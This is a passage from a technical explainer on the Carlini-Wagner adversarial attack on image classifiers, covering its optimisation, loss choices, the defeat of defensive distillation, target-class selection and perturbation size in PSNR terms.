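In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the choice among the three methods mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit margin as f and random targets, the mean L2 norm was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping. Projection did marginally better than tanh, the method they chose, but with tanh any optimiser can run on w without modification.

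### Running the search

The whole L2 attack goes as follows.

1. Pick a value of c and set w to match the original picture.
2. Compute the logits, the sum of distance and loss, and its gradient with respect to w. Let the optimiser update w, and repeat for thousands of steps.
3. If the search has produced the label t, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one. Narrow the range by binary search and keep the closest adversarial example.
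4. Start again from random points near the original picture.
5. Round the result to whole pixel levels and repair it if the label has changed.

For the second step, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser common in training neural networks. It sets a separate step size for each variable, using running averages of that variable's recent slopes and of their squares. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps, though Carlini and Wagner ran it for 10,000 to be thorough.

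Carlini and Wagner justified choosing the smallest c that works with an experiment on MNIST, where they tried values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. The smallest c that worked came within 5% of the best result in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. So the rule is usually good, but it occasionally misses an example noticeably closer to the original image.

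The random starts in the fourth step guard against poor local minima. If the closest adversarial example found so far is at distance r, the attack draws new starting points from the ball of radius r around the original picture.

The attack takes far more computation than FGSM. Trying 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each requires 200,000 gradient computations from a single starting point, while FGSM requires one. Carlini and Wagner reported that no attack took more than a few minutes per picture, which would not deter an attacker. The extra computation matters more to a defender who wants to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

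### Rounding to whole levels

The search treats pixels as real numbers, but an image file stores only whole-number levels. Rounding hardly affects FGSM, because a shift of 0.1 is about 25 levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops right at the decision boundary, where rounding by half a level can move the image back out of the target class.

This happens in the four-pixel example. On the 0 to 255 scale, the solution is 207.19 for pixels 1 and 2, 111.56 for pixel 3 and 143.44 for pixel 4. Rounding gives 207, 207, 112 and 143. With those values, k leads s by 0.020 and t by 0.027, so the classifier outputs k.

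Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Here it would first lower pixel 3 from 112 to 111, which puts t ahead of k by 0.004 but leaves it 0.016 behind s. Raising pixel 1 from 207 to 208 then puts t ahead of s as well. The L2 norm rises from 0.451 to 0.452. They found that the search never failed for any of their attacks, and they report success rates for the rounded pictures.

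### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven functions, each meant to fall to zero or below when the classifier outputs t. They tested each function with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 random instances, with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps of Adam for each. They found the same ranking on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and published the MNIST figures. The table gives the results for random targets with the tanh method. The means cover successful attacks only.

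| Function | What it measures | Mean L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy for t, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | Lead in probability of the strongest rival over t, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | A smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | 0.5 minus the probability of t, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | A logarithm of the probability of t | 3.58 | 100% |
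| f₆ | Lead in logits of the strongest rival over t, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | A smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100% |

The attack uses f₆, with the cut-off moved from zero to −κ. f₂ succeeded on fewer than half the pictures, presumably the easier ones, which would explain its better mean. When Carlini and Wagner took the hardest target for each picture, f₂ succeeded on 18% of them and f₆ on all of them. They reported a factor of three difference in quality between the best and worst functions.

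Their explanation starts from the finding in the previous section that t's logit rises almost linearly on the way from a picture to its adversarial example. The probability of t therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for a long stretch and then climbing steeply near the boundary. If the network gives t a probability of one in a million, a step that raises t's logit by 0.1 raises its probability by only about one in ten million. Close to the boundary, the same step raises it by about 0.025.

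An attack that minimises 0.5 minus the probability of t, as f₄ does, therefore needs an enormous c to start moving away from the original picture. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f₄ was about a million. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so the slope of f grows several hundred thousand times during the search. Near the boundary, the same c makes f far outweigh the distance term, and the search greedily lowers f when it should also be keeping the perturbation small. No single c suits the whole search. The logit margin has roughly the same slope throughout, so a single c can keep it balanced against the distance term.

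The same explanation doesn't fit cross-entropy well, although Carlini and Wagner apply it there too. The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels the small factor that makes the probability's slope vanish. The remaining slope with respect to t's logit is t's probability minus 1. In the four-pixel example, this is −0.998 at the start, almost as steep as it can get, and it weakens as t's probability rises. Carlini and Wagner also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven functions, which doesn't fit the published results well either. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with changes about 25% larger than f₆ needed, while the three functions that use plain probabilities failed on roughly half the pictures.

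The printed formulas don't show what caused the 25%. The one for f₁ has a minus sign that would drive the attack away from t, and the one for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so both probably contain misprints. But like f₁, f₅ uses a logarithm of t's probability, and its mean was within about 3% of f₆'s, so the logarithm alone is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall of f₁.

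Cross-entropy does have a disadvantage in a search for the smallest change. Because it weights rivals by their probability, it still counts those that t has already overtaken. If cross-entropy replaces f in the four-pixel example, the smallest c that reaches the boundary is 0.167, and the L2 norm there is 0.469, about 4% more than with the margin. At that point t has just caught up with s but already leads k by 0.49, so part of the change went into pushing k down further than necessary. The margin depends only on the strongest rival, and f stops decreasing once t leads that rival by κ.

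### The L-infinity and L0 versions

Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise the L-infinity norm by putting it in place of the squared L2 norm, but got very poor results. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its slope is zero for every other channel. Suppose two channels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The norm penalises only the first, so the next step may reduce it to 0.49 while f pushes the second up to 0.50. Now the norm penalises only the second, and the following step can swap them back, so the search oscillates without making progress.

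Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ at the same time:

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1, which no change can exceed. If the search finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that solution. It stops when the search can no longer keep every change below τ. The penalty applies to every channel whose change exceeds τ, so the search reduces those changes together. The attack starts c at a very small value and doubles it until the search succeeds.

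In the four-pixel example, a perturbation produces t only if pixels 1 and 2 change by at least 0.3125 on average. After eleven reductions, τ is 0.314, and a perturbation within that limit can still produce t. None can at the next threshold, 0.282, so the attack ends with a largest change of at most 0.314. This is so close to 0.3125 partly by luck, because multiplying τ by 0.9 each time can leave the last threshold up to 11% above the smallest that would work.

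The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering f, resets it to its original value, and freezes it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer produce an image classified as t by changing only the remaining pixels.

### The defence that the attack was built to test

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a recent proposal by Papernot and colleagues and one of the most promising defences of the time. In the original tests, it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and developers could apply it to almost any network by retraining the network.

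Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network, the teacher, labels the training pictures with probabilities, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1", and the smaller network learns from these soft labels. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature T, by which softmax divides every logit:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

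The developer trains the teacher at a high temperature, typically T = 100, and uses it at that temperature to produce soft labels. The developer then trains the second network on these labels at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the network is ready for use.

The last step stopped the earlier attacks. The toy classifier in the first section had logits of 4, 2 and −1 and gave "cat" a probability of 87.6%. To give the same probabilities at T = 100, it would need logits of 400, 200 and −100, and training at that temperature pushes a network towards values of this size. At T = 1, the "cat" logit is then 200 higher than the "dog" logit, and softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that such networks normally use, so the computer rounds it to zero.

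Carlini and Wagner found the same inflation in real networks. The average L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in the distilled network. The gradient of the distilled network's softmax output was almost always zero after rounding, so L-BFGS stopped without making progress.

In exact arithmetic, the targeted cross-entropy loss would still have a steep slope, but a program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm loses the information needed to compute that slope. The logit margin avoids this problem because it doesn't use softmax. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes f and its slope 100 times larger, and the binary search compensates with a c 100 times smaller. In the four-pixel example, the smallest useful c would drop from 0.094 to 0.00094, and the perturbation would stay the same.

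The table gives the average size of the change each of the three versions of the attack needed on distilled networks, for a random target and for the hardest target. All three versions succeeded on 100% of the pictures.

| Version | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 19 | 36 | 15 | 29 |
| L2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
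| L-infinity | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST but somewhat understates the effect for CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 change for a random target was 0.33 without distillation and 0.60 with it. Still, 0.60 is a small change for a picture with 3,072 channels, and distillation offers little security because it leaves every picture open to attack.

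Papernot and colleagues had also reported that higher temperatures gave more protection, with the success rate of their attack on MNIST falling from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at a range of temperatures and saw the same drop with that attack. With their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example. Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original images.

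The attack by Papernot and colleagues, known as JSMA, changes a few pixels at a time to raise t's logit relative to the others. One version already used logits, so rounding could not explain its failure. It treated all changes in the logits as equally important, so it might reject a pixel that raised t's logit by 10 if it also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Inflated logits made this problem much worse. The Carlini-Wagner margin avoids it by comparing t's logit only with the largest of the others.

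An attack can also defeat defensive distillation using softmax probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified JSMA to divide the logits by T before softmax and use the gradient of the resulting probabilities, with a simpler rule for choosing pixels. This raised the success rate on a distilled MNIST network from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels changed. The same modified attack reached 86% on an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network harder to attack. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

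The episode changed how researchers test defences. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists nearby or because something superficial blocks the search, and a low success rate alone does not show which. In a talk about the work, Carlini and Wagner told designers to test a defence against the strongest attack available, because robustness against weak attacks is useless.

### The attack as a standard test

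The Carlini-Wagner attack was the strongest available for some years. Stronger attacks now exist, but researchers still use it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger benchmark than FGSM that requires more computation, and *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack.

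AutoAttack is a fixed series of four attacks that Scionis and colleagues call the de facto standard for measuring robustness. It does not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Scionis and colleagues also left out of their own pool of seven minimum-norm methods. But one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses the central idea of Carlini-Wagner, minimising a ratio of logit differences. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change this ratio, because the common factor cancels.

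In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared the attack with newer ones. They allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture, and counted any wrong label as a success. They scored each attack by its "optimality", which is 100% if the attack always finds a change as small as the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. The table shows the scores of five implementations of the L2 version on three CIFAR-10 networks.

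| Implementation | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.5% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 84.4% |
| Best attack of any kind | 98.9% | 88.7% | 98.4% |

On the undefended network, the better implementations come within about 3 points of the best attack. They fall far behind on the network with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes. The best and worst library implementations differ by 31 points on the undefended network, so a researcher who picks the wrong library can make a network look more robust than it is. ART computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, so each step takes two backward passes instead of one. TorchAttacks used only about 400 of its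 2,000 passes on the undefended network.

The attack's original settings call for 200,000 steps from each starting point, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit both the search for c and the steps of Adam into the same 2,000 passes. The scores therefore show what the attack achieves with limited computation, and its best possible results may be better. They also don't directly measure how well the attack reaches a chosen label.

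The L-infinity version did worse. Its average optimality on the CIFAR-10 networks was 62.5%, which put it among the five worst L-infinity attacks in the benchmark. Plain FGSM scored about the same, 62.9%, when it could search for the smallest ε that worked. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarised the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and named four newer attacks as consistently the strongest, but they still listed the difference of logits among the popular choices of loss.

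AutoAttack, the newer standard, can fail as the older attacks did on distillation. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give a network extra dummy classes. With one such defence on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 58.61% of the pictures correctly classified at ε = 8/255, which would normally count as strong robustness. An attack designed around the dummy classes showed that this figure greatly overstated the defence's robustness. The comparison includes the Carlini-Wagner attack, limited to 100 steps, as one of its baselines.

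## How the target class is chosen, and what it costs

In targeted FGSM, the target class t is the label in the loss J(x, t). In the Carlini-Wagner attack, t is an index in the margin f, which subtracts t's logit from the highest of the other logits. Neither formula specifies how to choose t, so the attacker or the researcher who designs the test chooses it. To target another class with either attack, the attacker changes t and runs the attack again.

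The choice of target class can matter as much as the choice of attack. The four-pixel classifier from the previous two sections has three classes, so an attacker who starts from s can aim at k or at t.

| Target | Smallest L2 norm | Smallest L-infinity norm | Targeted FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.25 | 0.125 | Succeeds once ε exceeds 0.125 |
| t | 0.451 | 0.3125 | Fails at every ε |

### Rules for picking the target

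An attacker with a practical aim picks whichever target class serves that aim, but researchers who want to know how well an attack works in general need a rule for choosing the target.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the rule of targeting the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. For a well-trained network, this class is usually very unlike the correct one, so a successful attack causes a more serious error than confusing two breeds of sled dog. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common the milder errors are. They started from 19,025 pictures that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that received any wrong label from a network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the new label was among the fooled network's top five predictions for the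 original picture. Of the examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% received another canine label. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong label drawn at random would be a canine about 13% of the time.

Another common rule is to draw the target at random. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) warns that this makes results fluctuate, because some targets are easier than others, and suggests choosing targets by rank instead. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) fixes the targets in advance so that no attack gets easier ones than another. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target is the next class, so class 3 gets target 4, and class 9 wraps around to target 0. On ImageNet, the target is random but the same for every attack.

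Carlini and Wagner report three cases for each attack. The average case uses a random wrong label. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong label and keep the one that was easiest or hardest to reach. This takes nine attacks per picture on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but would take 999 on ImageNet, so there they sampled 100 targets. Such a sample includes the easiest label only about one time in ten, so the best-case perturbation is usually somewhat too large, and the worst-case perturbation too small. It is also unclear how closely they followed this plan, because they label the two columns in their ImageNet table "untargeted" and "least likely", and the least likely class need not be the hardest to reach.

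A target can also be chosen by the meaning of the labels. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compares the most and least similar labels as targets, measuring similarity with three neural networks (BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP) and the dictionary WordNet. Aiming at the least similar label could push predictions further from the correct class, by about a third of the full ranking of classes. That figure includes attacks that missed their target.

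### Label leaking

Targets also help researchers avoid label leaking when they train or test a network on one-step attacks. As described earlier, label leaking occurs when a network trained on untargeted FGSM pictures learns to infer the true label from the perturbation.

A linear classifier with two classes, A and B, shows how a perturbation can reveal the label. Suppose its score w·x is high for A and low for B. To raise the loss for the true label, FGSM subtracts ε · sign(w) from every picture of A and adds ε · sign(w) to every picture of B. A network trained on these pictures can learn to detect the pattern and read the label from its sign, whatever the picture contains. The pattern varies more in a deep network, but Kurakin and colleagues believe the perturbation from a single step is still simple enough for the network to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used iterated attacks,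 whose perturbations are more varied.

A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label, but misclassifies the one made from the same picture without it. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused so many errors on that network.

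A random target contains no information about the true label, and the least likely class depends only on the network's output. A step towards either kind of target also moves the image away from the label the network currently predicts, but this adds no information beyond that prediction. Kurakin and colleagues trained versions of Inception v3 on several one-step attacks and tested each on images made by untargeted FGSM with the true label. The table gives the share of these images that each version classified correctly.

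| Attack used in training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM, ε = 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Label leaking inflates the 85.3% figure, so it doesn't show that the network is nearly immune to the attack. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with any one-step attack that uses the true label, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead. For training, they recommend a random or least likely target, since training on examples made with the predicted label gave almost no protection.

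Hiding the true label from the attack may not prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. After such training, a measured correlation between gradients turned slightly negative over a range of small ε. A step along the gradient from the unaltered image can then lower the loss it was meant to raise. Kurakin and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. When they used the least likely class in both training and testing, accuracy on attacked images still rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8.

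Researchers also disagree about which one-step attack is stronger. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) finds that FGSM with the true label does more damage than the random and least likely versions, and therefore uses it for training. Kurakin and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of pictures for ε between 2 and 32, compared with 69% to 73% for the step towards the least likely class with ε between 2 and 16.

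### What each choice costs

Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with one-step and iterated FGSM on 1,000 images from each data set. The table gives the mean L-infinity norm on the 0 to 1 scale, with the success rate in brackets. For ImageNet, the first and last columns show the results they label "untargeted" and "least likely".

| Pictures | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
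|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One-step FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | No success |
| MNIST | Iterated FGSM | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated FGSM | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
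| ImageNet | One-step FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | No success |
| ImageNet | Iterated FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each version of FGSM produced the target class, and counted the attack as a success however large that ε was. The one-step version still missed a random target on 98% of the ImageNet images, because a single step often ends in a class that is neither the original nor the target.

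The means include only successful attacks, which makes FGSM look better than it is. In the four-pixel example, FGSM reaches k at 0.125 and never reaches t, so its mean is 0.125, while an ideal attack that reaches both targets has a mean of 0.219. FGSM appears to need smaller changes than the ideal attack only because it fails on the harder target. The same bias affects the MNIST rows, where FGSM's mean rises only from 0.22 to 0.26 between the easiest and the random target, while its success rate falls from 100% to 42%. On ImageNet, FGSM reached few of the random targets, and its mean change for those was still more than ten times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reached every random target.

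FGSM's 100% success rate in the first ImageNet column is hard to reconcile with Kurakin and colleagues' results. The mean perturbation of 0.004 is about one level out of 255, but they found that at least 31% of pictures kept their correct label at every ε from 2 to 32 levels. Searching over ε could explain part of the gap, since a network may misclassify a picture at one ε and classify it correctly at a larger one.

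The iterated attack performs much more like the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, it finds smaller changes (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks find closer examples on all three data sets. On ImageNet, the two attacks tie for the easiest target, but for the least likely class the Carlini-Wagner attack finds changes a third as large.

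Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a channel by 0.0039, which matches their mean for the easiest target. The means for a random target and the least likely class are about 1.5 and 2.5 times as large, so the statement cannot hold for every label.

The next table gives the mean changes for their L2 and L0 attacks, which always succeeded.

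| Norm | Pictures | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0 (pixels) | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The hardest target class takes 1.9 times as much L2 change as the easiest on MNIST, 3 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 times as much on ImageNet, which has the most classes. The gap is even wider in the number of pixels changed. On ImageNet, the easiest target requires changing 48 pixels (0.05% of the image) and the hardest 5,200 (5.8%).

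(The 1.76 for MNIST differs from the 3.47 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the same loss function when they compared seven of them. The earlier figures are all fairly close to the squares of these, so they may be squared distances.)

The quality of the attack can affect the size of the perturbation as much as the choice of target does. On ImageNet, DeepFool, an older untargeted attack, needed a mean L2 change of 0.91 to cause any error, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed only slightly more, 0.96, to produce a randomly chosen label.

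### Why distant targets cost more

For a linear classifier, the L2 distance from a picture to the boundary between its label s and another class i is

(Zₛ − Zᵢ) / ‖∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₛ‖₂

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the numerator of this fraction as the distance the attack must cover and the denominator as the speed at which it covers it. The distance is large for a class to which the network assigns a low probability, so such a class is usually hard to reach.

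In the four-pixel example, k starts 5 behind s and t starts 6 behind, so based on the gap alone, t would need a perturbation 20% larger. But the gradient difference has a length of 20 for k and only 14.4 for t. Dividing each gap by this length gives the perturbation needed to overtake s, which is 0.25 for k and 0.416 for t, or 66% more. The target must also overtake every other class, including k, which raises the perturbation needed for t to 0.451. On ImageNet, a dog picture probably starts with fairly high logits for many other breeds, and an attacker who wants "airplane" has to raise its logit above all of them.

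The least likely class does not always require the largest perturbation, because the distance to a class is its gap divided by the gradient difference. A class with a gap of 8 and a gradient difference of 20 is at a distance of 0.4, closer than a class with a gap of 5 and a gradient difference of 10, which is at 0.5. Melamed and colleagues found this in real networks. On two ImageNet pictures, an attack on the most likely wrong class failed, but the same attack succeeded when aimed at the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

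How hard it is to reach a target class also depends on the starting class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore distinguish between the risk for one pair of source and target classes, the average risk for one target over all sources, and the average over all pairs. Among the MNIST digits that Carlini and Wagner show, the worst case was turning a 7 into a 6.

The probability a network initially gives the target class partly predicts how hard the attack will be. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tests three kinds of target on 100 pictures, using an attack that builds its examples on other networks and then tries them on the network under attack. With the second most likely label, which had an average probability of 8%, the attack always succeeded and needed 1.02 tries on average. With a competition data set's preset targets, whose probabilities were close to zero,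 it always succeeded and averaged 1.64 tries. With the least likely label, it succeeded 97% of the time and averaged 2.20 tries. A strong attack that is allowed a large enough perturbation may therefore reach even the least likely class with little extra effort.

There is weaker evidence that a target class is easier to reach when it is similar in meaning to the source. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* assumes that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) measures similarity with CLIP, a network that compares pictures by content. For all 12 multimodal language models tested in the paper, the source and target pictures were more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones. But the differences were small, and because the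 attacks were sorted by outcome afterwards, the comparison cannot show that similarity caused the success.

### Trying several targets to find the nearest error

Targets are also useful to researchers who don't care which wrong label they get. They aim at several classes in turn and count any error as a success, so the target only guides the search. In the four-pixel example, FGSM aimed at t produces k once ε passes 0.125. This fails as a targeted attack but succeeds if any error counts, and no smaller L-infinity change causes an error.

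Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why targeting each wrong class in turn can beat an ordinary untargeted attack. Suppose a picture has a single channel and a linear classifier has three classes. Raising the channel's value brings the score of class 1 closer to that of the correct class, but can't push it higher within the perturbation limit. Lowering the value can push the score of class 2 above that of the correct class. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point, so half of all random starts lead towards class 1 and get stuck. With two random starts, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, while running the attack once against each wrong class always works.

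In a million trials with random linear classifiers of three classes, an untargeted attack with two starts found 96.16% of the reachable errors. When only one wrong class was reachable, it found 92.39%. Gowal and colleagues proved that trying every target class always finds the best attack on a linear classifier under the usual limits. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases where the untargeted attack does better.

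*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) builds this idea into AutoAttack. Two of its four attacks, targeted versions of APGD and FAB, aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. APGD is an iterated attack that adjusts its own step size, and FAB is a minimum-norm attack. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB compares only the target class with the correct class.

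Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of APGD on defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and of FAB on CIFAR-10 networks only. The targeted version left fewer images correctly classified in 35 of 36 cases for APGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest gap was for APGD on a CIFAR-10 network, which kept 48.41% accuracy against the untargeted version and 35.93% against the targeted one. But the targeted attacks had nine runs per image and the untargeted ones had five, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better.

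AutoAttack chooses the nine highest logits and ignores the denominator of the fraction above. Melamed and colleagues compute the whole fraction for the 100 most likely wrong classes and attack the nine with the smallest values, using only APGD. Their method takes at most 1,900 passes through the network per picture, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. On every network, it fooled the network on all the pictures that AutoAttack did and a few more. On five ImageNet networks, accuracy fell by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three of the 5,000 test pictures. Better targeting therefore mainly saved time. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100, which they tried on one of these networks, did not change the result.

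Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to build a series of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the result per pass through the network. The options included untargeted runs, random restarts and runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. With 4,000 passes per picture, the algorithm selected no targeted runs for any norm. With 12,000, targeted runs used 5,200 passes under the L0 norm and 4,700 under L2, but only 100 under L-infinity, where random restarts used 8,700.

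## What a large perturbation does to a picture

An L-infinity norm of 0.064 or an L2 norm of 0.96 gives little idea of how the altered picture looks. The two numbers are on different scales, but simple arithmetic puts them on the same one.

### From norms to decibels

The mean squared error (MSE) between two pictures is the average of the squared channel changes, which equals the squared L2 norm divided by the number of channels, n. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this error in decibels. On the 0 to 1 scale,

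PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE) = 20 · log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Lossy compression of ordinary 8-bit pictures typically gives a PSNR of 30 to 50 dB. PSNR is computed from the squared L2 norm of the error divided by n, which removes the effect of picture size.

FGSM moves every channel by ε, so the MSE is ε², the L2 norm is ε√n, and the PSNR is −20 · log₁₀(ε) for a picture of any size. Doubling ε lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. The table gives the results for a 299 × 299 colour picture.

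| ε in levels out of 255 | ε on the 0 to 1 scale | L2 norm | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0078 | 4.1 | 42.1 dB |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 16.2 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 32.5 | 24.0 dB |
| 64 | 0.251 | 130 | 12.0 dB |

These figures don't account for clipping, which can keep a channel that starts near 0 or 1 from moving by the full ε. If a picture's brightness values cover the range evenly and the attack raises as many channels as it lowers, clipping removes a fraction 2ε/3 of the squared error. That is 2% at 8 levels and 17% at 64 levels, where clipping raises the PSNR from 12.0 to 12.8 dB.

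The same conversion works for the mean norms that Carlini and Wagner published for random targets on ImageNet. The last two columns below are calculated from those means, not measured. The calculation gives only a bound for the two attacks in the middle rows, because they need not change every channel by the full amount.

| Attack | Published mean | Typical change per channel, in levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
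| One-step FGSM | L-infinity 0.064 | 16.3 | 23.9 dB |
| Iterated FGSM | L-infinity 0.01 | at most 2.6 | at least 40.0 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | L-infinity 0.006 | at most 1.5 | at least 44.4 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | L2 0.96 | 0.47 | 54.6 dB |

One-step FGSM's perturbation has an L2 norm of about 33, some 35 times that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so the Carlini-Wagner attack's typical change of 0.47 levels is an average across channels. Its L2 norm of 0.96 would result if about 60,000 of the 268,203 channels moved by one level and the rest stayed the same. FGSM's mean covers only the 2% of pictures on which it reached the target.

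Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, measured L2 norms directly, though for untargeted attacks. Using 1,000 pictures, they looked for the weakest setting of each attack that still fooled the network. Against Inception v3, the mean L2 norm was 4.30 for FGSM and 0.23 for Carlini-Wagner, which correspond to peak signal-to-noise ratios of 41.6 and 67.1 dB. Against a related network, Inception-ResNet v2, the means were 40.0 for FGSM and 0.35 for Carlini-Wagner. An L2 norm of 40 corresponds to an ε of about 20 levels, so FGSM can need a large perturbation even when any wrong label will do.

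### Where the noise shows

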